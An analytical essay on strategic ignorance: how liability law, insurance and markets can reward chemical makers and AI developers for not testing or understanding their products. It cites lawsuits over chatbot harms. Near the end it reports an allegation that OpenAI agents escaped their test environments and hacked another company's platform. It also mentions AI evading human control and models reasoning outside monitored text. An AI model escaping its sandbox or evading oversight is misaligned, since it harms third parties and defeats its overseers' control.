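# Organizational incentives that discourage understanding the systems one builds

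## What strategic ignorance is and why AI raises the question

Strategic ignorance means being ignorant of something, or being able to claim ignorance, because it is advantageous. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have studied it mostly in companies and government offices. Examples include a manufacturer that never tests its product for slow-acting harm and an executive who prefers not to hear how the sales team meets its targets. The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are an obvious place to look for it because they sell products they admit they do not fully understand.

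AI developers' admission that they don't understand their models is odd given how much they spend on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the models' inner workings as poorly understood and reports that companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed $750 billion in computing commitments (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In the same filing, it warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models keep to their intended goals "may decline" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations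 work."

Every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, now has a team working to understand them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, claim that no earlier industry created whole divisions to understand its own products. That is probably an exaggeration, since drug companies spend a good deal on finding out how their compounds work. One explanation for what AI companies still don't understand is that the problem is hard and people are working on it. Another is that some of the ignorance suits the companies. Both could easily be true of the same company, about different questions.

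### What the builder of a model may not know

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If an email filter blocks a message from someone's bank, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and change it. A trained model has no such line because nobody writes down the patterns it uses. Its developers set up layers of simple calculating units, feed in enormous amounts of text or images, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between units (the "weights") whenever the output is wrong. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen that developers cannot design specific behaviors the way software engineers do. Instead, he said, "you're sort of growing it."

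Training produces a very long list of numbers. The developer owns them all and can read any one, but lacks an account of what they do together. This ignorance is unusual because no outsider is withholding anything. The numbers and the computations they carry out are the model's internals, as distinct from its visible behavior. Interpretability research tries to explain that behavior by what happens inside the model. The introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, says of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

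A builder may not know how its model behaves, even apart from how it works internally. Developers learn about a model's behavior by testing it, but the tests miss things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. A developer can also run out of tests that are hard enough. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a risk assessment of an unreleased model in August 2026 and said it was less confident in the result than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability.

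The harm a model causes depends as much on the people who use it as on the model. Tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. Establishing this requires studying the users, which takes time, because neither test scores nor even a complete map of the model's weights would be enough.

A builder can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate an AI system without understanding its internals. In his view, reliability under real conditions is what matters. That seems right where people can see and count the failures, but it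 is less comforting where tests predict behavior badly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a reason to expect more such cases: as models improve, they do more of their problem-solving outside the written reasoning that developers can read, so developers who look only at the text may catch less.

The distinction also matters for the evidence. Most of what researchers know about strategic ignorance comes from chemicals and drugs and concerns harm, while most of the public worry about AI concerns the systems' internals. An argument that goes from untested chemicals to unexplained weights needs to show that the same incentives apply.

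### Secrecy, manufactured doubt and plain not knowing

The sociologist Linsey McGoey introduced the phrase "strategic ignorance" to sociology in 2007. In an interview with the magazine New Humanist, she defined it as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. She contrasted this with the usage of psychologists and behavioral economists, who mean a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts. The difference matters for companies because a company can be organized so that nobody ever writes a bad report, even if no one who works there would be afraid to read it.

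McGoey's article *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), which uses the licensing of the antibiotic Ketek as its case, treats ignorance as a productive asset that helps institutions command resources, deny liability after a crisis, and assert expertise when outcomes are unpredictable. Denial is the most familiar use. When the British phone-hacking scandal broke in 2011, Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the newspaper at its center, said he had known nothing of the crimes. In the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), McGoey conceded that chief executives cannot know everything their staff are doing, but said they benefit from that ignorance. The law offers a partial answer in willful blindness, the doctrine that treats deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. Lawyers have called it the "Ostrich Instruction" since the 1860s, according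 to McGoey's *The Unknowers* (2019). She doubts that the doctrine is effective very often, and regards the convictions of executives at the energy company Enron as a fairly isolated success.

Her concept includes companies that hide evidence of environmental harm, which makes it too broad for the question of whether firms avoid understanding their own products. A firm that hides a finding already knows it. This is secrecy, and an order to hand over documents can defeat it. The same order achieves nothing if the firm never ran the study, because no document exists.

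Manufactured doubt also differs from strategic ignorance, because it creates uncertainty in other people and doesn't require the organization to be ignorant itself. The standard example is the tobacco companies, which paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than their own scientists thought it was.

Most ignorance is ordinary rather than strategic. Fernández Pinto describes the historian Robert Proctor's scheme, in which ignorance can be a "native state" (a gap that research has yet to fill), a "lost realm" (a by-product of decisions to study some things and not others), or a "strategic ploy" that someone maintains on purpose. Much ignorance about AI plausibly belongs to the lost realm. Amodei, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, said that interpretability had no commercial value when Anthropic began to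 invest in it. He offered this as proof of the company's commitment, but it also suggests why a less committed company would have skipped the work. Such a company saves the cost of the research but gains nothing from the ignorance itself, so it would welcome the findings if they were free. A strategically ignorant company would still prefer not to have them.

A company's admission of ignorance can be both honest and useful to it, so we can't tell from its candor which sort of company it is. Every company going public has to list its risks for investors, as Mills points out, and shareholders will find it harder to sue over a risk that the company warned them about.

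### Why anyone would refuse free information

On the face of it nobody should mind the letter. Suppose a person must choose an action *a*, and the payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) depends on that action and on some unknown fact about the world, *s*. Someone who has to choose without knowing *s* takes the action with the best average payoff, max E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]. Someone who learns *s* first can pick the best action for each case, and expects E[max *u*(*a*, *s*)]. In every such problem

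E[max *u*(*a*, *s*)] ≥ max E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where each maximum runs over the available actions. The proof is one sentence long: the informed person can always do what the uninformed person would have done, and sometimes can do better. For a lone decision-maker, then, free information never lowers the expected value of the best choice. At worst it is useless.

The argument assumes that the payoff depends only on what the chooser does and how the world is. If courts, customers, regulators or rivals treat a company differently because of what it knows, the knowledge itself changes the payoff and the argument's guarantee no longer holds.

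Suppose a company can sell a product for a profit of 100 or shelve it and earn nothing. The product has a one-in-five chance of a hidden defect that would do 400 worth of damage, and a free test would reveal it.

| Who pays for the damage | Sell untested | Test, and sell only if sound |
|---|---|---|
| The company, in every case | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (100 − 400) = 20 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |
| The company if it has tested, otherwise the customers | 100 | 80 |

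The test is worth 60 to the company on the first line but costs it 20 on the second, even though the test itself is free, because a bad result prevents a sale. Meanwhile, the customers bear an expected loss of 80 that testing would have spared them.

The numbers are invented, and the second line rests on the strong assumption that only the company can trace the damage to its source. If outsiders can trace it with probability *p* and make the company pay, selling untested is worth 100 − 80*p*. This is less than 80 once *p* exceeds one in four, so in this example ignorance is more profitable only when outsiders are fairly unlikely to trace the damage. Customers may also make ignorance less profitable by paying more for a tested product, and a regulator may do so by refusing to let an untested one be sold.

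As early as 1997, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that ignorance was the rational choice for many chemical makers. She cited the economist Steven Shavell's observation that information about a product's toxicity can have negative value. Game theorists know of other handicaps that can be advantages for a similar reason. The Ribbonfarm blog essay *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015) gives the example of an irrational negotiator, who may win concessions by credibly threatening things that a rational one cannot. This handicap helps only in dealings with other people.

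### Ignorance that research could remove

An incentive not to know explains nothing if the thing was unknowable anyway. Wagner's most useful contribution here is a distinction between two sorts of uncertainty that, in her view, courts and commentators tend to blur. Preventable ignorance exists because nobody made a reasonable investment in research. Irreducible ignorance is the sort that no presently available method can remove. (Her own terms are "preventable scientific uncertainty" and "trans-scientific uncertainty", the latter borrowed from the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg.)

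Chemical testing has examples of both preventable and irreducible ignorance. One or two laboratory tests may be enough for a rough first screening of a substance's dangers, so a manufacturer that lacks even this is to blame for its own ignorance. But to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, an experimenter would have to dose three million animals, keep three million more for comparison, and feed all six million for at least a year and a half. Nobody runs this experiment, which is possible but prohibitively expensive, so the line between preventable and irreducible ignorance is partly a judgment about how much it is reasonable to spend.

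An episode at Anthropic looks like a case of preventable ignorance in AI. The company's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. The assessment had left out the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Safeguards were missing on those platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later corrected the rating to low. Finding the gap required someone to check which filters were running on each of the company's own systems, not a scientific breakthrough.

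No one can yet fully explain why a frontier model gives the answers it gives, and the people best placed to do so have turned to narrower goals. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic. These shifts are decent evidence that a full explanation is hard to produce, but they don't prove it is impossible, since Lindsey's main reason is that current safety work needs the researchers' help.

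The line between irreducible and preventable ignorance may also be moving. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the picture of neural networks as tangled black boxes, said that most of their neurons are readable. Neel Nanda of DeepMind disagreed, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). If Cammarata is right, some ignorance that looked irreducible in 2025 will have become preventable, and developers who leave it in place will no longer be able to defend it as unavoidable.

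### What a charge of strategic ignorance has to show

To call an organization strategically ignorant, one must show that it could have answered a question at reasonable cost, that it benefits from leaving the question open beyond the money it saves on research, and that this benefit influenced its choice. The last condition needs its own evidence because organizations often profit from gaps in their knowledge that nobody planned.

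The feedback platforms meet the first condition. It is doubtful that they meet the second, because although a rating of "very low" reads better than "low", the company would probably gain little from a mistake it later had to correct in public. There is no evidence that they meet the third, and the correction is some evidence against it. A developer's failure to explain every answer a model gives does not meet the first condition, even though lacking that explanation might be convenient. Failure to answer a smaller question about the same model, which existing tools could settle in a few weeks, might well pass.

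McGoey's example of the defense company BAE Systems comes closer to a full case. In her account, Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, pressed the attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the company to avoid the embarrassment of having corruption exposed. Investigators were already at work, so the question was presumably answerable, and the government stood to gain from silence. But the government's stated reason was national security, so whether the case meets the third condition depends on whose account of the motive one believes.

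McGoey told New Humanist that nobody knows how common strategic ignorance is, because the most successful examples are never detected. A test that demands evidence of motive will therefore miss some guilty organizations. Without that requirement, the charge would fit every company, because they all have unanswered questions and something to lose. Evidence short of a confession can count, such as a manager cancelling a study just after the first bad result or a lawyer advising against starting one. Firms across an industry may also reveal a motive if they start testing more when the law changes, even though the tests are no cheaper or better than before.

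## How liability can make it cheaper not to look

A company benefits most from staying ignorant when outsiders cannot trace a harm back to it. In her 1997 article, Wagner argued that American courts had put the makers of slow-acting chemicals in roughly this position. This was an unintended effect of an ordinary rule about which side in a lawsuit has to prove what.

### Immunity for ignorance, penalty for knowledge

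Someone who sues a manufacturer has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. This is easy enough when a ladder collapses, but much harder when a worker breathes solvent fumes for years and develops cancer two decades later, because smoking, another chemical or chance could equally have caused it. In such cases courts expect scientific research showing that the substance can cause the disease. Joseph Sanders, who surveyed the lawsuits over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, concluded that without laboratory studies, studies of exposed people and experts to present them, "the plaintiff has no case."

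Victims can seldom produce this research themselves. A cancer study in animals cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s and took years. By 1987, government laboratories had run such studies on only 308 of the tens of thousands of substances in commerce. That leaves the manufacturer, which can generally expect to escape liability if it does no research, just as it would if science could not answer the question. Wagner calls the protection for manufacturers that do no research "immunity for ignorance".

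If the manufacturer does the research and finds a risk, lawyers for the victims can obtain the study and build their case on it. Some courts accept a "state-of-the-art" defense, which protects a manufacturer that tested as thoroughly as the science of the day allowed. But plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, and not every state recognizes the defense. New Jersey's supreme court allowed it for a drug in 1984 and refused it for asbestos in 1986. A company whose testing falls slightly short of the standard loses the defense and has also produced evidence that can be used against it.

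Companies that found a hazard could face more regulation as well as liability. Federal law in the 1990s required chemical makers to report adverse findings, and a maker that did so could expect regulators to demand more tests or move to restrict the product. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, similarly criticized environmental law in general for not requiring companies to assess the harm they might do, and for subjecting them to additional regulation when they do assess it.

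Even a company that is confident in its product has reason to fear a study, because a suggestion of harm can attract lawsuits against a fairly safe product. Lawsuits over the drug Bendectin multiplied after a single study in 1979 suggested a link to birth defects. Scientists came to agree that the drug was at most a weak cause of them, but it left the market in 1983.

The immunity has limits. Victims can usually prove their case without the maker's help if the injury is immediate, or if the disease is so rare that it points to a single substance, as the cancer mesothelioma points to asbestos. Wagner's argument is strongest for slow, common harms that have many possible causes. Some harms from AI, such as a companion app's effect on loneliness, fit this description much better than others.

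### How little the chemical makers tested

Wagner says no toxicity research existed for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce, citing a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. But the survey's figures for some 48,500 unregulated chemicals average 79%. Nobody had studied any of these chemicals well enough for a complete health assessment. The share with no toxicity information was smaller for products that generally needed a regulator's approval before sale, at 25% for drugs and drug ingredients and 38% for pesticides.

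Cost alone does not explain this very well, since the most basic screening test cost about $3,000 per chemical. But Wagner also describes a market in which customers assume products are safe and so won't pay extra for a tested one, and research that clears a chemical benefits every rival that sells it. A company in such a market might skip even a $3,000 test out of neglect rather than strategy, and the survey results are consistent with either explanation.

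She also compiled her own data on 43 chemicals from the list in a federal right-to-know law, counting the patents, safety studies and court opinions on each. There were typically ten to a thousand times as many patents as toxicity studies, which shows that industry was interested in the chemicals. Melamine, for instance, appeared in 19,678 patents and had six long-term laboratory studies, while N-nitrosomorpholine appeared in 12 patents and had 57. Across all 43 chemicals, the number of patents was almost uncorrelated with the number of long-term animal studies (a correlation of 0.09). Researchers at universities and institutes wrote 95% of the human studies whose authors she could check, although manufacturers may have paid for some of them.

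The correlation between studies of exposed populations and court opinions was 0.94. This is weaker evidence that the law penalizes research than it appears, though Wagner finds it compelling. More than half of the 43 chemicals had no population studies and no court cases at all, and three forms of xylene with identical figures count as separate chemicals. Lawsuits also prompt research, as Sanders found with Bendectin, so the studies may be a result of litigation as well as a cause of it.

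She concedes that nobody can prove that liability rules cause manufacturers to avoid research. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results secret. She doubts that many did, given what happened to companies caught with damaging studies in their files.

Her best evidence concerns individual companies that already had reason to investigate their products. Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. It checked leftover tampons against its manufacturing specifications, but it had still not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection by the time a toxic shock case came to trial. At A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, a project coordinator wrote after nearly three years of sales that "it is about time that data are collected". Both companies ended up in court anyway, and Robins went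 bankrupt. If they were counting on ignorance to protect them from liability, they misjudged how much victims could prove without their help.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, broadens the earlier argument. She now puts more weight on companies that manipulate the scientific record about their products, which she says can be cheaper than giving up a harmful but profitable activity. Much of this is manufactured doubt, so it does not directly support the older claim that companies choose not to know. But, building on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", she also proposes liability rules that would make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unexamined.

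The changes to American chemical law since 1997 mostly concern the regulator. Under the old statute, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that many people would be exposed to it, before it could order tests. Danger was hard to show without those tests, and in the early 1980s only about 17% of the notices that companies filed for new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. The Lautenberg Act of 2016 lets the agency order tests when it needs the information to assess a chemical, and requires it to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. Companies still do not have to run a standard set of tests before they file, and the act did not change the victims' burden of proof. Not knowing a chemical's risks therefore protects a company less from the regulator than it used to, but about as much in court.

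### What looking costs the company

Some invented figures illustrate how immunity and penalty combine. A product has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $1,000 million of damage. A $5 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $50 million fix would then leave a 30% chance that the damage still happens. Victims prove their case 10% of the time with only outside evidence and 60% of the time with the company's own test report. When they win with the report, the court adds $500 million in punitive damages because the company knew about the flaw.

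| Expected cost, $ million | Not looking | Looking |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 5 |
| Fix | 0 | 5 |
| Compensation to victims | 10 | 18 |
| Punitive damages | 0 | 9 |
| **Total for the company** | **10** | **37** |
| Damage done, whoever pays for it | 100 | 30 |
| **Total for society (test, fix and damage)** | **100** | **40** |

The company saves $27 million by not testing, while society loses $60 million. The test accounts for only $5 million of that saving, so the company would skip even a free test. The problem lies in the decision to test, because the company would certainly fix the flaw if it found it. A fix and the remaining liability would cost $320 million, against $900 million for leaving the flaw alone.

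In general, let *p* be the chance of a flaw, *D* the damage, *t* the cost of the test, *f* the cost of the fix, and *r* the chance that the damage happens despite the fix. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the victims' chances of proving their case without and with the company's evidence, and *K* the punitive damages. Provided that the company would fix any flaw it found, not looking is cheaper whenever

*p* *q*₀ *D* < *t* + *p* [*f* + *r* *q*₁ (*D* + *K*)]

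Society, which bears the damage whether or not anyone proves it, does better if the company looks whenever

*t* + *p* (*f* + *r* *D*) < *p* *D*

A company has a reason to stay ignorant at everyone else's expense when both inequalities hold.

In this example, the immunity is enough by itself to discourage testing, and the punitive damages make looking even more expensive. Without them, looking still costs $28 million. Even if the company's report also made no difference to the victims' chances, looking would cost $13 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of not looking.

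Raising the damages strengthens the incentive not to look. If *D* doubles, not looking costs $20 million and looking costs $55 million. This happens because *r* *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀. The fix cuts the chance of damage to about a third, but the evidence makes the company six times as likely to pay for any damage that occurs.

The result depends on the figures. If victims could prove their case 60% of the time without any help from the company, not looking would cost $60 million and the company would test. It would test as long as they could prove their case more than 37% of the time. The example also leaves out the sales a scandal would destroy, which are another reason to look.

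### Strict liability, negligence and monitoring

If victims could always prove their case and courts awarded no punitive damages, testing would cost the company $40 million and not testing would cost it $100 million. These are the same as the costs to society, so the company would test. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, reached this result for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. Because it pays either way, it gains by learning which precautions are worth taking.

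Under negligence, a company pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the court judges this by what the company actually knew, a company that never tested had no reason to fix anything and pays nothing. Testing would cost it $10 million on average, half for the test and half for the fix. Even if the test were free, the company would still expect to spend $5 million on the fix, so, as Shavell found, it may refuse information however cheap it is.

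If the court instead goes by what the company should have known, skipping the test counts as careless and costs the company $100 million, while looking still costs it $10 million. The company saves $90 million by looking, although society saves only $60 million, because a company that has taken reasonable care does not pay for the damage that remains. A negligence rule can therefore encourage people to spend too much on information. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) trace this effect to work by Shavell and Louis Kaplow.

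All of this assumes that victims can prove what injured them. Wagner objects that Shavell's favorable assessment of strict liability depends on victims having a source of proof other than the manufacturer. That seems right, because even a strictly liable company pays nothing for a harm nobody can prove.

A different argument for negligence applies when the ignorance is innocent. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) considers harms that nobody has yet conceived of. The first lawsuit alerts everyone to the new harm under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the court must also say what precautions were due. Other companies can infer something from that ruling about how likely the harm is, which they would have to work out for themselves under strict liability. This advantage depends on somebody bringing the first case with enough evidence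 to get a ruling, and it does little about a company that suspects a problem and prefers not to check.

American companies are generally liable for crimes that their employees commit at work, even against express instructions. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued that this liability can discourage companies from monitoring their employees, because monitoring also makes the government more likely to learn of the crimes it fails to prevent.

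*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. Brokers cheat less when they know they are recorded, which lowers the firm's expected penalties (the "deterrent effect"). But when a broker cheats anyway, prosecutors can demand the tapes, which raises the expected penalties (the "liability enhancement effect"). If the second effect is larger, the firm is better off not recording, and a bigger fine gives it more reason not to. Doubling the damages has the same effect in the case of the untested product.

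This problem arises only with measures that make wrongdoing easier to detect. Tighter security at a drug warehouse prevents theft without producing much evidence about the thefts that still happen. Arlen and Kraakman think strict liability is usually the best way to encourage such precautions. They are writing about employees' misconduct, but the same reasoning applies to products. A company that fears lawsuits still has good reason to add a safety guard to a machine, but less reason to keep a careful record of how the machine fails.

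They recommend setting high penalties and reducing them for companies that monitor and report. The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, adopted in 1991, were an attempt at this. In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Arlen (2012) argued that the reductions are too small to outweigh the added risk of punishment. The percentage reductions are smallest for large firms whose managers took part in the crime, where the government most needs the firm's help. She cites a finding that crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after the guidelines were adopted as before. That fits her theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that compliance programs don't catch much. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring.

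Insurance can give people a reason to avoid learning about a risk, even when proof is not an obstacle. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model someone who dislikes risk and can learn, for free, whether an activity is dangerous. Someone who stays ignorant can buy insurance priced for the average danger. Finding out allows better precautions, but the price of insurance then depends on what the person learns.

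In the flawed product example, if victims always prove their case, a company that doesn't test is certain to pay $100 million for full insurance. A company that tests has a 90% chance of paying $5 million and a 10% chance of paying $355 million for the test, the fix and a $300 million premium. Testing is much cheaper on average, at $40 million, but a company that a $355 million bill would ruin might still prefer the certain $100 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble "classification risk" and show that it can give information a negative value for the person who gets it, under both strict liability and negligence.

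The model probably fits a doctor or a small firm better than a large corporation, whose shareholders can spread their risks over many companies. The result also depends on whether insurers can tell who has looked. In earlier work by the same economists, information was always worth having if insurers could not tell.

Insurance also protects the people who might have asked questions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors of companies had to pay out of their own pockets. A director with that protection has little financial reason to press for an unwelcome study.

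### Willful blindness and the expert's knowledge

The doctrine of willful blindness is the courts' most direct answer to people who avoid facts on purpose. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent. The Court held that the subsidiary had been willfully blind. Under its test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Neither negligence nor recklessness is enough.

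The second requirement excludes people who merely fail to investigate, as an earlier case, *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), shows. A man had rented a house to someone who used it for illegal gambling, and the trial judge told the jury that it could infer knowledge from suspicion combined with indifference to the truth. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this. In his view, the doctrine applies only to people who take steps to keep themselves from finding out, and a landlord who shows no curiosity has not done so. Without that limit, juries could convict someone of a crime that requires knowledge merely for being careless.

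The company with the untested product would probably meet neither requirement. A 10% chance of a flaw is not a high probability, and failing to commission a test looks more like the landlord's lack of curiosity than like the fryer maker's silence toward its own lawyer. A manager who cancels a third test after seeing two bad results is at much greater risk of liability. So the doctrine applies to people who stop looking once they suspect the answer, but tends to miss those who never look at all.

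It also supplies only one missing element, knowledge. Knowledge matters for many crimes and often for punitive damages. In an ordinary product case, however, the hard part for victims is proving what made them ill, and a company's state of mind can't show that its solvent causes cancer.

Negligence law gives less protection to a company that never investigated. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a suit by an insulation worker against asbestos manufacturers, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with the science on their products and test them. Under this rule, a company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody there read the medical journals. The rule is close to the version of negligence that would lead the company in the example to test.

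But Clarence Borel's lawyers could point to decades of research on asbestos, much of it by people outside the industry. When nobody has studied a product, even an expert would not know of the danger. Victims who accuse the maker of failing to test must still show what a test would have found and that the product injured them. Wagner regards the duty to test as well established in American law, but she argues that in practice victims can challenge a manufacturer's safety decisions only in the small share of cases where a substantial body of research already exists. The duty therefore has the most force against companies whose products someone else has already investigated.

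## Whether liability law rewards AI developers for not knowing

Few outsiders can study a frontier model, because AI developers employ most of the leading experts and hold most of the technical information. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that this makes the incentive Wagner found among chemical makers more dangerous in AI. He considers tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, the only legal institution that governs AI development in any general way. It also gives developers reasons not to investigate risks that everyone else relies on them to find.

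### Test records as a defense and as evidence

A developer that tests a model thoroughly can show a jury the records as evidence of reasonable care. But the records may also show that the model can cause the kind of harm the victim suffered, which helps to prove causation, and that the developer knew about the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks much of developers' reluctance to test already comes from market pressure, since a bad result hurts a company's reputation, and that the prospect of lawsuits adds to it.

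He acknowledges that none of this is unique to AI, but he sees two reasons why it matters more there. The first is that federal agencies can demand tests or disclosures from the makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, which partly offsets the fear of lawsuits. He writes that AI developers face no such regime. This is slightly too strong, because California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, as he notes elsewhere. The second is that some of the worst possible harms, such as AI systems evading human control, are still poorly understood, so society needs the research more than it does for a familiar product.

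The argument is deduced from incentives. Ramakrishnan warns against assuming that AI companies are purely self-interested, but he thinks it is just as unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

### What developers have told the courts

So far, developers sued over a model's dangerous behavior have based their defense on what they know. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behavior, and found none. In each case, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

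*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, is the best-known example. It concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allegedly after encouragement from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a rival Google product, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that GPT-4o "passed that testing".

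A developer without test records would have had nothing to put in that answer. Chemical makers could often avoid this disadvantage of ignorance because the cases against them failed on causation. But tests help such an answer most when the model passes them. An open-ended study of whether long conversations harm vulnerable people might have produced findings for the plaintiffs to quote.

No jury has yet decided whether OpenAI tested enough. In January 2026, a judge coordinated *Raine* with a dozen similar cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The court approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, and the litigation could last for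 years.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an earlier suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it and held that such chatbots are products, which allowed product liability claims. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, before any trial. Ramakrishnan takes the refusal to dismiss as some evidence that victims of egregious model behavior will be able to prove negligence. The evidence is fairly weak, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

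Developers may also have avoided pleading unpredictability for reasons specific to these cases. The risk that a chatbot will respond badly to a suicidal user is now well known, and California has passed a law that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. A developer whose model did something unprecedented, in a state without such a law, might be more tempted to argue that nobody could have predicted it.

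### Suits over what a developer had noticed

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not told the police. The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Its lawyers allege that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Survivors had sued earlier that month, accusing the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

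This comes close to penalizing knowledge, because the accusation that OpenAI consciously decided to keep quiet depends on its having noticed the danger. A developer that monitored nothing could not face that accusation. In December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) also reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times.

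If the judges accept that OpenAI had no duty to warn, detecting a dangerous user will be less of a legal risk for developers, though the victims may get no compensation. If the judges reject that argument, developers' incentive to monitor will depend largely on how courts treat those that do not monitor at all. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer should sometimes be liable for a suicide if readily available monitoring would have detected strong signs of the user's distress. Under that rule, a developer that switched off its monitoring could still be liable.

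Developers can also be sued over what they failed to notice. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups accuse five frontier developers of unfair business practices. They allege that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. The groups seek a court order rather than damages, so losing the suit would mainly restrict how the companies operate.

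### Behavior that nobody could predict

The law professor Gabriel Weil has been arguing with Ramakrishnan since 2024 about whether ordinary negligence law can handle systems whose makers do not understand them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) was a reply to an article in which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave liability a secondary role.

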